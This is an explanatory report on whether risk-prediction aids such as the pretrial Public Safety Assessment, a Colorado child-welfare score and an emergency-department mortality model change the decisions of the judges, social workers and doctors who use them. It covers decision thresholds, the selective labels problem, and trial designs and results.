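# Whether risk-prediction aids change the decisions of the people who use them

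## What is a risk-prediction aid, and how could it change a decision?

A risk-prediction aid estimates how likely an outcome is for one person and shows that estimate to a human, who makes the decision. Courts use these aids when deciding whom to release before trial, child-protection agencies when deciding which families to investigate, and hospitals when deciding how to treat a patient. The estimate may be a percentage, a number on a scale or a label such as "high risk", and it usually comes from a formula fitted to records of past cases. Supporters expect better-informed officials to make better decisions. Whether they do depends on how they respond to the estimate, not only on how accurate it is.

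Dozens of US jurisdictions give their judges the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which scores the risk that a defendant will miss a court date, be arrested again, or be arrested for a violent offence while awaiting trial. In the four Utah counties described in *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026), the judge makes the first release decision without a hearing, using a file that contains the charges, a paragraph or two by the arresting officer, any criminal history the judge chooses to look up and, in some cases, the PSA report.

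In one large Colorado county, teams of about five social workers meet each weekday morning to review new reports of abuse or neglect and choose which families an investigator should visit. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a trial there of a tool that scores each child from 1 to 20. The score represents the chance that the agency will place the child in foster care within two years. The tool's predictive power comes mostly from the family's past dealings with the agency, and it does not use the allegation that the team has just heard. A score of 1 means a chance below 0.5 percent, 15 means 14 percent and 20 means 48 percent. The percentage appears in a corner of the screen, but the teams seem to have talked only about the score. They knew that the scale was uneven, but 15 out of 20 still sounds much worse than a 14 percent chance.

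The medical example comes from an emergency department in Maastricht, in the Netherlands. In the trial protocol, *Machine learning for risk stratification in the emergency department (MARS-ED)*, the study team uses laboratory results and demographic details to calculate a patient's risk of dying within 31 days, and shows it to the attending physician.

### Prediction, recommendation, decision, outcome

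A prediction is an estimate of how likely something is, such as a 30 percent chance that a defendant will be arrested again if released. It can be checked against what actually happens, at least across many cases. A recommendation names an action, such as cash bail, and data alone cannot show whether that action is right. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, calls a recommendation a "normative mapping from predictions to actions". Two officials can agree on every prediction and still recommend different actions because they differ on how much risk is worth bearing for the sake of someone's liberty. The Colorado and Maastricht tools gave only predictions, while the PSA usually comes with a recommendation.

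The human makes the decision and may have good reason to depart from the score. Trainers in Colorado gave the workers two examples. State law requires an investigation when a clear allegation of sexual abuse comes in, even if the child has no history with the agency. A child with a long history will probably score high, but the team should not investigate if the new allegation does not meet the legal definition of abuse or neglect.

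The judge's decision also differs from what happens to the defendant afterwards. Imai and colleagues use "release" as shorthand for a judge's decision not to require cash bail, but warn that the defendant may still be held on other charges or for immigration proceedings, detoxification or a psychiatric evaluation. In Dane County, Wisconsin, the judge chooses between cash bail and a signature bond, which requires a signed promise instead of money up front. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) points out that this choice does not determine whether the defendant goes free.

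The Colorado score predicts placement in foster care, which is itself a later decision by the same agency. The developers chose this outcome because it was one of the firmer signs of severe concern in the agency's records. But the agency's purpose is to prevent harm to children, and placement is at best a proxy for that harm.

### How the PSA and the DMF work

A philanthropic foundation now under Arnold Ventures developed the PSA in 2013. According to the *Guide to Pretrial Advancement Readiness* from Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research, the national initiative that helps courts adopt the tool, the researchers started with 1.5 million cases from nearly 300 jurisdictions and could use about half of them. In the rest, the defendant had stayed in jail or the data were incomplete.

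The resulting aid applies simple arithmetic to nine factors: age and eight items about the current charge and criminal history. It leaves out race and gender. Each factor carries a fixed number of points, which *Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2021) lists in full. For example, an invented defendant is 22 years old and faces a non-violent charge. The defendant already had another charge pending at the time of the arrest, and has one misdemeanor conviction and one missed court date in the past two years.

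| Factor | Missed court | New arrest | New violent arrest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 22 or younger | – | 2 | – |
| Pending charge | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| One misdemeanor conviction | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One recent missed court date | 2 | 1 | – |
| Total points | 4 | 7 | 2 |
| Displayed result | 4 out of 6 | 5 out of 6 | No flag |

The software converts the missed-court total (at most 7) and the new-arrest total (at most 13) to separate scales from 1 to 6. It reports the violence score only as yes or no, with yes meaning 4 points or more.

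The Decision Making Framework (DMF) is the local table that turns these scores into a recommendation. In the Dane County version, as Ben-Michael and colleagues simplify it, the table recommends a signature bond if both six-point scores are below 5 and cash bail otherwise. It also automatically recommends cash bail for anyone with a violence flag, a serious violent charge or an extradition. The recommendation for the invented defendant is therefore cash bail. A year later, at 23, the same person would lose the two points for age, which would lower the new-arrest score to 4 and change the recommendation to a signature bond.

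Under Montana Courts' *Montana Pretrial Release Conditions Matrix* (2026), the 22-year-old's scores lead instead to "Release Level 2", which means court reminders and a check-in at least once a month. The 23-year-old also gets Level 2. Montana and Dane County score defendants by the same rules, so the difference between cash bail and a monthly check-in comes entirely from what local officials thought the scores should lead to. According to a footnote to the Montana table, the conditions are based on how an advisory committee's members allocated pretrial resources. The table also shows the local record for each score. It lists 57 percent of people with a new-arrest score of 5 as likely to stay free of arrest.

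Montana's table is a newer type. Arnold Ventures replaced the DMF with a "Release Conditions Matrix" in 2018, and Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *Responsible Use of the PSA* urges courts still using the DMF to switch. The new tables should not recommend detention or money bail, raise the level automatically because of the charge, or color the high-risk cells orange or red. Montana still has some automatic increases, for repeat drunk driving and domestic assault. The Dane County trial tested the DMF. Under either type, the judge can depart from the recommendation.

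### The threshold model

The standard account of how a probability turns into an action comes from medicine. Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, worked out how probable a disease must be before a doctor should treat it without further tests. The same reasoning fits a judge or a social worker. It tells them to intervene when

p × C_miss > (1 − p) × C_false

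- p is the decision-maker's own belief about how likely the outcome is if nobody intervenes. The aid's estimate may influence p but is not the same thing.
- C_miss is the cost of standing back when the outcome would have happened, compared with having intervened.
- C_false is the cost of intervening when the outcome would not have happened, for instance by jailing someone who would have stayed out of trouble.

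The left side is the expected cost of standing back and the right side the expected cost of stepping in. Collecting the terms in p gives

p > t, where t = C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

and t is the decision threshold. Only the ratio of the two costs affects it. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, write the same quantity as 1 / (1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating a patient who has the disease and H the net harm of treating one who does not.

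Suppose a judge weighs the harm of a needless detention as 3 and the harm of a missed one as 7, so t is 3/10, or 0.30. The judge puts the defendant's chance of a new arrest at 0.25 and decides on release. The aid then displays a higher estimate. This new information raises the judge's own estimate to 0.35, which is above t, so the judge detains the defendant instead.

Suppose instead that the belief stays at 0.25, but a page full of risk scores makes the judge mind a missed case more, raising its weight from 7 to 12. The threshold falls from 0.30 to 3/15, or 0.20, so the judge again detains. The judge has learned nothing about the defendant, but has changed to a policy that nobody voted for. The judge was willing to jail up to 7 people needlessly to stop 3 who would have offended, and is now willing to jail up to 12 to stop the same 3.

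The judge's record would show the same switch from release to detention in both cases, so it can't distinguish them. To address this difficulty, Green and Chen (2021), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, split a decision into two stages: a person first estimates the risk, then balances it against other things, such as the harm of detention. In an online experiment with 2,140 laypeople, they asked for both the risk judgment and the decision, and found that risk-prediction aids altered both stages. Advocates of the aids generally assume that they affect only the first. Because the participants were not judges, the experiment shows that aids can change how people balance risk against other things, but not how common this is in courtrooms. A recommendation might also move the threshold for detention by shielding a judge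 from blame when a released defendant offends, which is consistent with Albright's evidence from Kentucky.

The simple formula assumes that intervening prevents the outcome. This is roughly true of jail while it lasts, since a jailed defendant cannot miss court or commit an offence outside. It is a much bigger assumption for cash bail or a visit from an investigator. Djulbegovic and colleagues relax it by adding the share of bad outcomes that the treatment prevents. If the judge counts any detention as 3 units of harm and a new offence as 10, preventing an offence gains a net 7, as before. With another intervention that also does 3 units of harm but prevents only half of the offences, the average gain per would-be offender falls from 7 to 2, and the threshold doubles to 3/5, or 0.60. A judge who believes the risk is 0.35 should now leave the defendant alone.

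Imai and colleagues extend this objection by sorting defendants according to what they would do with and without cash bail. "Safe" defendants would avoid rearrest either way, and "hopeless" ones would be rearrested either way. "Preventable" defendants would be rearrested only without bail, and "backlash" defendants only with it. The simple threshold model includes only the safe and preventable groups. An ordinary risk score doesn't distinguish preventable defendants from hopeless ones, because both would be rearrested if released without bail. Two defendants with identical, perfectly accurate scores may therefore differ in whether bail would prevent a rearrest.

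The medical case fits the assumption poorly for another reason. A referral to palliative care is meant to provide comfort and support, not to prevent the patient's death. The model still works if C_miss stands for what a dying patient loses without the referral.

### Where an effect can get lost

An estimate on a screen changes what happens to someone only if the decision-maker looks at it and believes it enough to shift p. The shift must be large enough to move p across t, and the decision-maker must then take an action that alters the outcome.

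People who have a risk-prediction aid may not look at it. The Colorado workers faced no penalty for ignoring the tool, and Grimon and Mills found scores in the teams' notes for at least 73 percent of the decisions in which the tool was available. The teams may have looked at scores more often than that, since a note-taker can forget to write one down.

It is harder to observe whether an aid changes what a doctor believes about a patient's risk. Doctors in the Maastricht trial saw the mortality score after making a preliminary plan, and according to ReachMD's *MARS-ED Trial* (2026), they changed the plan for 1 of 644 patients. That figure alone does not show why the plans so rarely changed. The doctors may have distrusted the score, already held much the same view of the risk, or thought the plan was right at any plausible level of risk.

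Parikh, Ferrell and colleagues (2025) measured beliefs and decisions separately in *The Impact of Machine Learning Mortality Risk Prediction on Clinician Prognostic Accuracy*. They showed 51 oncologists written cases of advanced lung cancer and asked for a life expectancy and for decisions about care, then repeated the questions after adding a survival estimate from a hypothetical algorithm. At first, 54.9 percent of the doctors' life expectancies fell within a third of the benchmark, and that share rose by 20.9 percentage points after they saw the algorithm's estimate. Recommendations to refer the patient to palliative care changed by only 0.7 points, and recommendations to discuss future care by 1.3. The doctors revised their beliefs, but rarely by enough to cross the threshold of risk at which they would decide differently. This may be because early referral already has strong support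 for this disease. A doctor who would refer nearly every such patient has a threshold close to zero, so a more accurate prognosis gives that doctor little reason to act differently.

The decision-maker has little control over the last link. If a judge demands cash bail because of a high score, that does not change the defendant's liberty if the defendant pays that afternoon or another court was holding them anyway. In Colorado, the team decides only whether an investigator visits. The investigator, who does not have the tool, then decides whether the allegation holds up and whether to offer services or recommend removing the child. Any benefit to the child has to come through those later steps.

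## How can researchers tell whether an aid changed a decision, and for the better?

A judge's decisions may match a tool's recommendations three times out of four even if the tool has little influence, because the judge would often have made the same decisions without it. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* reports that in the Dane County trial, the judge's decision matched the recommendation in 75.5 percent of cases when the judge could see it and 69.9 percent when the judge could not, so only the difference of 5.6 percentage points is evidence that the judge relied on the tool.

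A small change in how often people agree with a tool can hide many changed answers, because switches towards the tool and switches away from it offset each other. Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton (2021), in *The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions*, recruited 531 online workers to predict whether past offenders in Pennsylvania had been arrested again within three years. About half of the workers gave a yes-or-no answer before seeing the tool's risk estimate and could then revise it. They changed 10.2 percent of their answers, but their agreement with the tool rose only from 61.7 to 65.4 percent. Since each change either created an agreement with the tool or ended one, roughly 7 answers in 100 changed to match the tool and 3 in 100 changed to differ from it.

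### Weight of advice

When people give their judgment as a number, researchers can measure reliance case by case:

weight of advice = (final − initial) / (advice − initial)

Suppose a social worker puts a child's risk at 20 percent, the aid shows 40 percent, and the worker settles on 30 percent. The weight given to the aid's advice is (30 − 20) / (40 − 20), or 0.5. A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it fully. The measure is unreliable when the person's first estimate is close to the aid's. Someone who starts at 39 percent, sees 40 and moves to 42 gets a weight of 3. Fogliato and colleagues therefore left out cases in which the gap was 5 points or less, and found an average weight of 0.37 in the rest.

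The weight a person gives to advice doesn't show whether the advice was good or whether the person's new estimate crossed their decision threshold.

The formula also needs an initial judgment, which courts and agencies don't normally record. Researchers can ask for one, but asking may change how people treat the advice. Fogliato and colleagues tested this by randomly assigning workers either to commit to an answer first or to see the tool's estimate straight away. On average, workers who committed first started 18.8 points from the tool's estimate and finished 13.3 points from it, while those who saw the estimate straight away gave answers 16.1 points from it. Many psychologists would expect those who committed first to end up further from the tool, because a number seen at the outset can act as an anchor.

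Because the assignment was random, 18.8 points is a fair estimate of how far everyone's answers would have been from the tool's if they had not seen it. By that measure, seeing the tool's answer moved people 5.5 points closer to it if they had already answered and 2.7 points closer if they had not, so asking for a first answer roughly doubled the tool's apparent influence. The researchers speculate that people who have already shown their own judgment feel freer to accept help, while the others want to prove that they are not just copying. Accuracy was almost identical in the two groups, although Green and Chen had found in a 2019 experiment that answering first improved people's predictions.

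Researchers can also collect unaided judgments on different cases from the aided ones. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), clinicians handled three patient cases alone before the researchers randomized them to one of two forms of AI assistance, so nobody had to answer twice about the same patient. But this design gives only an average effect, and practice or tiredness could also make later answers differ from earlier ones.

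### What people are asked to predict

The workers who judged the Pennsylvania cases estimated each offender's chance of a new arrest as a percentage and also predicted yes or no. Their pay rewarded them for answering yes whenever their own estimate was above 50 percent and no whenever it was below, but only about a third of them always did so. They predicted a new arrest for 26 percent of the offenders whose chance they had put below 50 percent. A researcher who had collected only the percentages and counted every estimate above 50 percent as a yes would have reported a false positive rate of 40.8 percent, but the rate for the workers' actual answers was 49.2 percent.

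The choice of question also changes how influential the tool looks. Workers who committed to an answer before seeing the tool's moved their percentage estimates more than a third of the way toward it. But the tool appeared to have little effect on yes-or-no answers, and committing first made no difference to how often final answers disagreed with the tool, which was 34.6 percent in both groups. Workers' own accounts are also unreliable. Those who committed first said they had revised about 34 percent of their yes-or-no answers, more than three times the true figure.

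The workers didn't have to make a decision to answer either question. Fogliato and colleagues had the real sentences for the same population. Judges sent 68 percent of drug offenders charged with felonies to jail or prison, compared with 21 percent of those charged with misdemeanors, although the two groups' rearrest rates were nearly the same, at 47 and 45 percent. The judges were sentencing according to the seriousness of the crime, which hardly affected the workers' predictions. An aid could therefore change what a judge believes about rearrest without changing most sentences. The setting was also very different from a courtroom in other ways. For example, half of the assessments took 10 seconds or less.

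### Selective labels

To find out whether an aid improved decisions, researchers need to know which decisions were mistakes. A judge can err by releasing someone who then offends or by detaining someone who would not have offended. Court records show only the first kind of mistake, because nobody learns what a detained person would have done if released, a limitation known as the selective labels problem.

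Researchers cannot tell whether an aid improved a judge's decisions by looking only at the people who were released, because a judge who detains every doubtful case will have an excellent record among the rest. They also cannot safely assume that detained people would have behaved like released people with the same criminal history, since the judge may have detained them because of something said in the hearing that was not recorded in the file. The online experiment avoided this problem because its cases came from records in which the later outcome was known for every offender. In a trial in a working court, researchers cannot observe what detained people would have done if released.

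### Why the difference can be known when the rates cannot

Ben-Michael and colleagues found a way around this in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*. Suppose that chance decides whether a judge sees the aid, and that there are 1,000 defendants in each arm of the trial. To keep things simple, the judge either releases or detains. These numbers are invented:

| | Without the aid | With the aid |
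|---|---|---|
| Released, no new arrest | 560 | 590 |
| Released, new arrest | 140 | 150 |
| Detained, outcome unknown | 300 | 260 |
| Total | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Let N be the number of defendants in each arm who would have no new arrest if the judge released all 1,000. Nobody knows N, but randomization makes it the same in both arms, apart from luck. Without the aid, 560 of these N people went free, so the judge needlessly detained the other N − 560. With the aid, the judge needlessly detained N − 590. Adding the mistaken releases gives the total number of mistakes:

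without the aid: 140 + (N − 560) = N − 420

with the aid: 150 + (N − 590) = N − 440

difference: (N − 440) − (N − 420) = −20

N cancels when we subtract one error rate from the other, so we can calculate the difference without knowing either rate. The aid prevented 20 mistakes per 1,000 defendants, which lowered the error rate by 2 percentage points. N could be anything from 590 to 850, so the error rate without the aid could be anywhere from 17 to 43 percent.

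The calculation combines the changes in detentions and new arrests, and gives 30 fewer needless detentions and 10 more mistaken releases. Someone who saw only that new arrests rose from 140 to 150 would call the aid a failure, while someone who saw only that detentions fell from 300 to 260 would call it a success.

Whether that is an improvement still depends on how much each mistake matters. The aid led to 40 more releases and 10 more arrests, so it prevented 30 needless detentions and added 10 mistaken releases. If a needless detention counts as 3 units of harm and a mistaken release as 7, the aid prevents 90 units and adds 70, so it helps. If a mistaken release counts as 12, the aid adds 120 units and does more harm than good. The break-even point is a decision threshold of 25 percent, which is the 10 additional arrests divided by the 40 additional releases.

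Researchers can use this argument without knowing everything the judge knew, which is its main advantage over methods that estimate what detained people would have done if released. But it assumes that the aid affects outcomes only through the decision. If a judge tells defendants that a computer has rated them high risk, and this frightens some of them into behaving, N is no longer the same in both arms. The argument also assumes that seeing the aid in earlier cases doesn't affect the judge's later decisions.

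Chance is also a serious problem. With 1,000 defendants per arm, the 95 percent confidence interval around the 2-point improvement would run from about 8 points better to 4 points worse. Excluding zero would require roughly 10,000 per arm. A trial that is large enough to detect a change in decisions can easily be too small to show whether they improved.

The calculation has two other limits. It counts a detention as correct whenever the person would have offended if released, even if the judge only set cash bail and it prevented nothing. It also can't give an exact answer for an algorithm deciding alone, because no arm of the trial tested this. When the judge detained someone the algorithm would have released, the outcome is missing and doesn't cancel out of the calculation, so the researchers could only calculate a range.

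### Comparing the designs

Randomizing whether decision-makers see the aid gives the cleanest comparisons, but many aids are introduced without a trial. Researchers then look for some other reason why similar cases were handled with and without the aid, or with different recommendations.

| Design | What researchers compare | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomized display | Cases, people or offices that chance assigns to have the aid or not | Average effect on decisions and, with enough cases, on mistakes | People may use an aid differently during a trial |
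| Staggered or accidental availability | Offices with the aid and offices still waiting for it, or days when it worked and days when it failed | Effect in ordinary work | Early adopters, or the days of a failure, may be unusual |
| Cut-off in the score | People just above and just below a line | Effect of a label or recommendation near that line | Says little about people far from the line |
| Before and after | The same office in two periods | Whether decisions or outcomes changed | Something else may have changed too |
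| Vignettes | Answers to written cases with and without the estimate | How beliefs and stated choices move | No real person bears the consequences |

The calculation with N also works when an aid is introduced in stages or its availability varies by accident, provided that chance determined which cases got the aid among those with the same recorded facts. A computer failure may come close to meeting this condition. A county that volunteers to go first probably doesn't, since it may have more enthusiastic staff or a chief judge who favors reform.

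Researchers can answer a narrower question by comparing defendants just on either side of the line where Dane County's table switches to cash bail. These defendants should be much alike, so a sudden jump in cash bail at the line would be good evidence that judges react to what they are shown. The comparison would not show what judges would do without an aid, because they have one in cases on both sides of the line. The displayed score also changes along with the recommendation, which makes it hard to tell which of them the judges reacted to.

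Before-and-after comparisons are the easiest to carry out but also the easiest to get wrong. Fogliato and colleagues point out that courts often adopt an aid as part of a wider reform, so a fall in detention may have little to do with the aid. Researchers can partly check for this by tracking a second outcome that the other changes would affect but the aid should not. If only the main outcome changes, the aid becomes a more likely explanation.

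Janse, Stel and colleagues (2024), in *When impact trials are not feasible*, describe a case from kidney transplantation. After the United States introduced a new index of donor-kidney quality, transplant teams more often discarded kidneys that the old system had classed as standard but the index rated as high risk. The increase was concentrated among kidneys whose label had got worse, which is harder to attribute to the passage of time than a general rise in discards would be. Yet patients who received such kidneys had lower long-term mortality than patients who stayed on the waiting list, which suggests that a better estimate of risk can lead to worse decisions.

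### How a trial can change the judges in it

When researchers randomize case by case, a judge may see a score for one defendant, none for the next, and then another score. Raji and Liu (2025) argue in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* that such arrangements affect how likely judges are to follow a recommendation they would otherwise have rejected.

A judge who wants to treat everyone consistently might ignore scores that appear in only half of cases. Suppose that always following a tool's recommendations would mean detaining 30 more defendants per 100 than the judge would alone. Suppose also that the judge follows the tool in 40 percent of disagreements when scores appear in half the cases, but in 60 percent when they appear in all of them. A trial that showed scores in half the cases would measure 12 extra detentions per 100 aided cases, compared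 with 18 after full adoption.

If judges start ignoring high-risk warnings once they have seen too many, a trial that shows them half the warnings will instead overstate the effect of showing them all. Lowering the score that counts as high risk makes this worse because it produces more warnings. Raji and Liu also consider judges who trust the tool less as they see it make mistakes, so that a trial of a less accurate tool finds a smaller effect on decisions. This fits bail poorly because selective labels hide many of the tool's mistakes from judges as well as researchers.

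Raji and Liu then simulated several judges using the Dane County data. Changing how often each judge saw the scores altered the estimated effect on decisions by as much as tenfold for non-white women and hardly at all for white men. The simulated judges were built to follow the theory, so this is evidence of how much the problem could matter, not of how real judges behave. The original researchers had looked for spillovers between cases and found none. Raji and Liu reply that the test reshuffled the order of the cases but kept the share with scores the same, so it could not have detected a judge reacting to that share.

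Researchers can give some judges the aid in every case and others in none, but this takes a lot of judges, because they differ greatly from one another, and it doesn't separate a first reaction from a settled habit. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomized trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 dealt with changes in users' behavior over time. They divide the overall effect into an immediate effect on first-time users and a habituation effect from repeated use. For example, an aid might raise the share of correct decisions by 5 points at first, then lower it by 7 as people stop checking the aid. Researchers who ran only a short trial would recommend the aid, even though it would eventually leave the court's share of correct decisions 2 points lower than before.

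Wang and Baiocchi propose a design in which some decision-makers always get the aid, some never do, some start using it at different times and some stop at different times. Researchers can use the group that stops to check whether people have become worse at deciding alone. The design needs many decision-makers, however. In one set of simulations, people grew more inclined to agree with the tool the more they used it. The design estimated the overall effect more accurately than case-by-case randomization once it had about 175 decision-makers if this habit could add up to 20 percentage points to the chance of agreement, or nearly 3,700 if it could add only up to 5. Few courts could supply even 175, and Wang and Baiocchi accept that a simpler trial may be preferable when decision-makers are scarce.

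### When a trial is not feasible

In medicine, Janse and colleagues recommend randomizing whole hospitals or clinics, because doctors apply what they learn from one patient to the next and talk to their colleagues. Such trials are expensive, and funders may refuse to pay without some sign that the aid will make a difference. Janse and colleagues therefore propose alternatives, which depend on whether the model is "decisive", meaning that a fixed threshold triggers treatment, or "assistive", meaning that the doctor weighs the estimate.

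Researchers can apply a decisive model's rule to old records and count how many decisions would have been different. One British study did this for 39,476 patients with chronic kidney disease. Switching from the existing guidelines to a rule based on predicted risk would have added 3,483 people to those referred to a specialist and removed 2,386. To learn whether patients would do better under the rule, researchers can compare the outcomes of people whose past treatment matched it with the outcomes of those whose treatment did not. But doctors usually have reasons for treating similar-looking patients differently, and those reasons may affect the outcome too.

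Decision curve analysis subtracts the harm of unnecessary treatments from the benefit of necessary ones, and repeats the calculation for different views of how much each matters. Researchers can then compare using the model with treating everyone or no one. The calculation assumes that everyone whose predicted risk is above the threshold gets the treatment and that the treatment works.

All three methods rely on an assumption about how doctors respond to the aid, so they are of little use when doctors are free to ignore it. For such aids, Janse and colleagues suggest interviews, before-and-after comparisons and surveys built around written cases. In one such survey, 60 Dutch kidney specialists decided whether to accept donor kidneys in six hypothetical cases, once without a risk estimate and once with one. The estimate made their decisions more similar and made the specialists feel more certain.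 There were no transplant outcomes, so the survey could not show whether the decisions had improved.

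## What happened when courts gave judges risk scores?

Hopes for risk scores in court rest partly on simulations. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) used machine learning to predict what defendants would do if released, then simulated using those predictions to decide who went to jail before trial. In one simulation, crime could fall by up to 24.7 percent with the same share of defendants in jail, or jailing could fall by up to 41.9 percent with no rise in crime.

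The researchers got around the selective labels problem by relying on the more or less random assignment of cases to judges. Strict and lenient judges therefore see similar defendants, so the behavior of the extra people a lenient judge releases gives some idea of how a strict judge's detainees would have behaved if released.

But the simulations also assumed that courts would act on every prediction. Researchers have studied what real judges do with risk scores by running two randomized trials, in Wisconsin and Utah, and by examining decisions after policy changes in Virginia, Texas and Kentucky.

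### More bail for high scores in Dane County, but no fewer arrests

From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, the prosecutor, defense lawyer and judge (in this county, a court commissioner) had access to the PSA report in a randomly chosen half of first hearings in Dane County, and nobody had access to it in the rest. The county had become interested in risk tools partly because of concern about racial disparities. The hope was that the PSA would lead to fewer arrests and missed court dates, less time in jail, or fairer treatment.

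The rise in agreement from 69.9 to 75.5 percent comes from 1,891 interim cases. The judge demanded cash bail about as often without the PSA (25.2 percent of cases) as with it (25.6 percent), but the counts in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* show two shifts that offset each other. When the DMF recommended cash bail, the judge imposed it in 43 percent of cases without seeing the recommendation and 52 percent after seeing it. When the DMF recommended a signature bond, the judge's use of cash bail fell from 15 to 11 percent. Each shift alone is close to what chance could produce, but the overall rise in agreement is clearer, with a standard error of 2.0 points.

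Using their method of comparing error rates, Ben-Michael and colleagues found that these shifts did not significantly improve the accuracy of the decisions. The judge wouldn't have done better by always following the DMF. For missed court dates and violent arrests, its recommendations had a significantly higher error rate than the judge's decisions, with or without the PSA, because they called for cash bail for more people who would have avoided these outcomes without it. That error rate treats a needless bail demand and a mistaken release as equally bad, so someone who worries far more about new crimes might still prefer the DMF. But the result weakens the argument that these tools would produce the simulated gains if judges followed them. It is less of a problem for Kleinberg and colleagues, who simulated a machine-learning model and not a nine-item checklist.

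The full results appear in Danser, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*. They give the decisions for defendants with a new-arrest score of 5, which is where the county's table switches to recommending cash bail:

| Decision at a new-arrest score of 5 | Without the PSA | With the PSA |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | 58% | 45% |
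| Cash bail of $500 or less | 19% | 30% |
| Cash bail above $500 | 23% | 25% |

The PSA affected these defendants, but nearly all of the effect was a move from no bail to low bail. Across all defendants, 28 percent of those in the PSA group were arrested again while their case was open, compared with 27 percent of the others. Danser and colleagues also found no significant difference in violent arrests, missed court dates, days in jail or racial fairness.

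They conclude that the PSA "simply had no effect" on these outcomes, which is a little too strong. In a sample the size of the interim one, a difference in arrest rates would have a margin of error of about 4 percentage points either way. The full trial was larger, but it could still have missed a change of about one point. It is very unlikely to have missed a fall as large as the one in the simulations, since 24.7 percent fewer arrests would have lowered the rate from 27 percent to about 20.

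### Why the arrests did not fall

Danser and colleagues offer two explanations, both of which they call best guesses. One is that the PSA poorly separated risky defendants from safe ones in Dane County. Among people who spent at least a day out of jail before their case ended, those with high missed-court scores missed court only modestly more often than those with low scores, and the pattern was similar for new arrests. But high scorers probably got out less easily and may have spent less time free, which would give them fewer chances to miss a hearing and make the score look less informative than it was.

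The other explanation is that requiring cash bail hardly affects what people do. Danser and colleagues estimate that only about 5 percent of arrested people would get into trouble with a signature bond but not with cash bail, and that the rest would behave the same way under either. The estimate depends on statistical assumptions, because nobody can observe the same person under both decisions, but if it is right, it would be almost enough to explain the result.

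Among defendants with a score of 5, the PSA moved about 13 in every 100 from a signature bond to cash bail. If cash bail would prevent misconduct by 5 percent of those 13, the extra bail prevented misconduct by 0.65 of a person per 100 defendants. The other 12 or so had to find the money or stay in jail, though their bail prevented no misconduct. The PSA also led to less cash bail for people with low scores, which would offset some of this small gain. If the 5 percent figure holds for all defendants, even a perfect score that the judge always followed could have prevented misconduct by at most 5 in 100, because bail would make no difference to whether the others committed misconduct.

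The unchanged number of days in jail is harder to explain. Wisconsin has no bail-bond companies, so defendants have to deposit the whole sum themselves. Perhaps many could afford $500 or less, and perhaps the lighter treatment of low scorers offset the added jail time of those who couldn't.

### More releases in Utah

The Utah trial was part of the same series of experiments, but its judges decided from a file, without a hearing. Imai and colleagues randomized by defendant, so anyone arrested twice stayed in the same group, and analyzed 9,855 first arrests. They left out some people with out-of-state records because the software could not read those records to produce a PSA.

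The judges released 924 of roughly 5,040 defendants without cash bail when they had no PSA, or 18.3 percent. With the PSA they released 1,137 of roughly 4,820, or 23.6 percent. Chance is a very unlikely explanation for a gap of 5.3 points in a sample this large. Adding up the cells of both trials' decision tables shows how differently the two sets of judges started out:

| | Dane County, without PSA | Dane County, with PSA | Utah, without PSA | Utah, with PSA |
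|---|---|---|---|---|
| DMF recommended release without cash bail | 63.5% | 64.7% | 66.0% | 64.1% |
| Judge released without cash bail | 74.8% | 74.4% | 18.3% | 23.6% |
| Judge's decision matched the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% | 42.3% | 48.3% |

The DMF's recommendations were about equally lenient in the two places, and showing them to judges raised agreement by about 6 points in both. In Dane County, where the judge was already more lenient than the DMF, this had no net effect on the release rate. In Utah, the judges were much harsher than the DMF, so agreeing with it more often mostly meant releasing more people. The effect of a risk-prediction aid on release rates therefore depends a good deal on how lenient the judges already were.

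The Utah judges still departed from the DMF's recommendations most of the time. When it recommended release, they required cash bail in 80 percent of cases without the PSA and 72 percent with it. When it recommended something stricter, they released about 15 percent of defendants with or without the PSA.

The trial's tables imply that about 16 percent of defendants without the PSA and 17 percent of those with it were arrested again within two years, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But most defendants in that comparison would have received the same decision with or without the PSA, so the method from Dane County gives a more useful answer. By that method, the PSA led to about 53 more releases for every 1,000 defendants. About 45 more people were released and not arrested again, and about 8 more were released and arrested again.

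On these figures, the PSA improved decisions unless a mistaken release is more than about five times as bad as a needless demand for bail. In the threshold model, the break-even point is a threshold of around 15 percent. That figure is rough because the estimate of 8 extra arrests could plausibly be anything from 2 to 15.

Imai and colleagues also reach a conditional conclusion, using a more elaborate method. They vary how much harm they assign to cash bail and to new crimes, and test for each combination whether the judges did better with the PSA or without it. The more harm they assign to cash bail, the wider the range of other assumptions under which the PSA helps. For some combinations, the trial data cannot show which was better. The answer can also change if the calculation accounts for whether bail would have prevented the arrest, which the "triage scores" they propose are meant to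 do.

### Leniency for the young in Virginia

In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) found that judges in Virginia overrode recommendations more systematically than habit or distrust would explain, which suggests that the judges had different goals from those the tool was built to achieve.

In the early 2000s, Virginia added risk scores to its guidelines for sentencing certain felonies. The guidelines recommended sentences without jail or prison for nonviolent offenders with low scores, and raised the top of the recommended range for sex offenders with high scores. Judges still made the final decision in both cases.

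The clearest sign that judges paid attention to the scores comes from people just on either side of a cut-off. In Stevenson and Doleac (2019), a working-paper version under the same title, nonviolent offenders who scored just low enough for the lenient recommendation were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison than those who narrowly missed it, and their sentences were about 23 percent shorter. Still, fewer than half of all the people recommended for an alternative to jail or prison got one.

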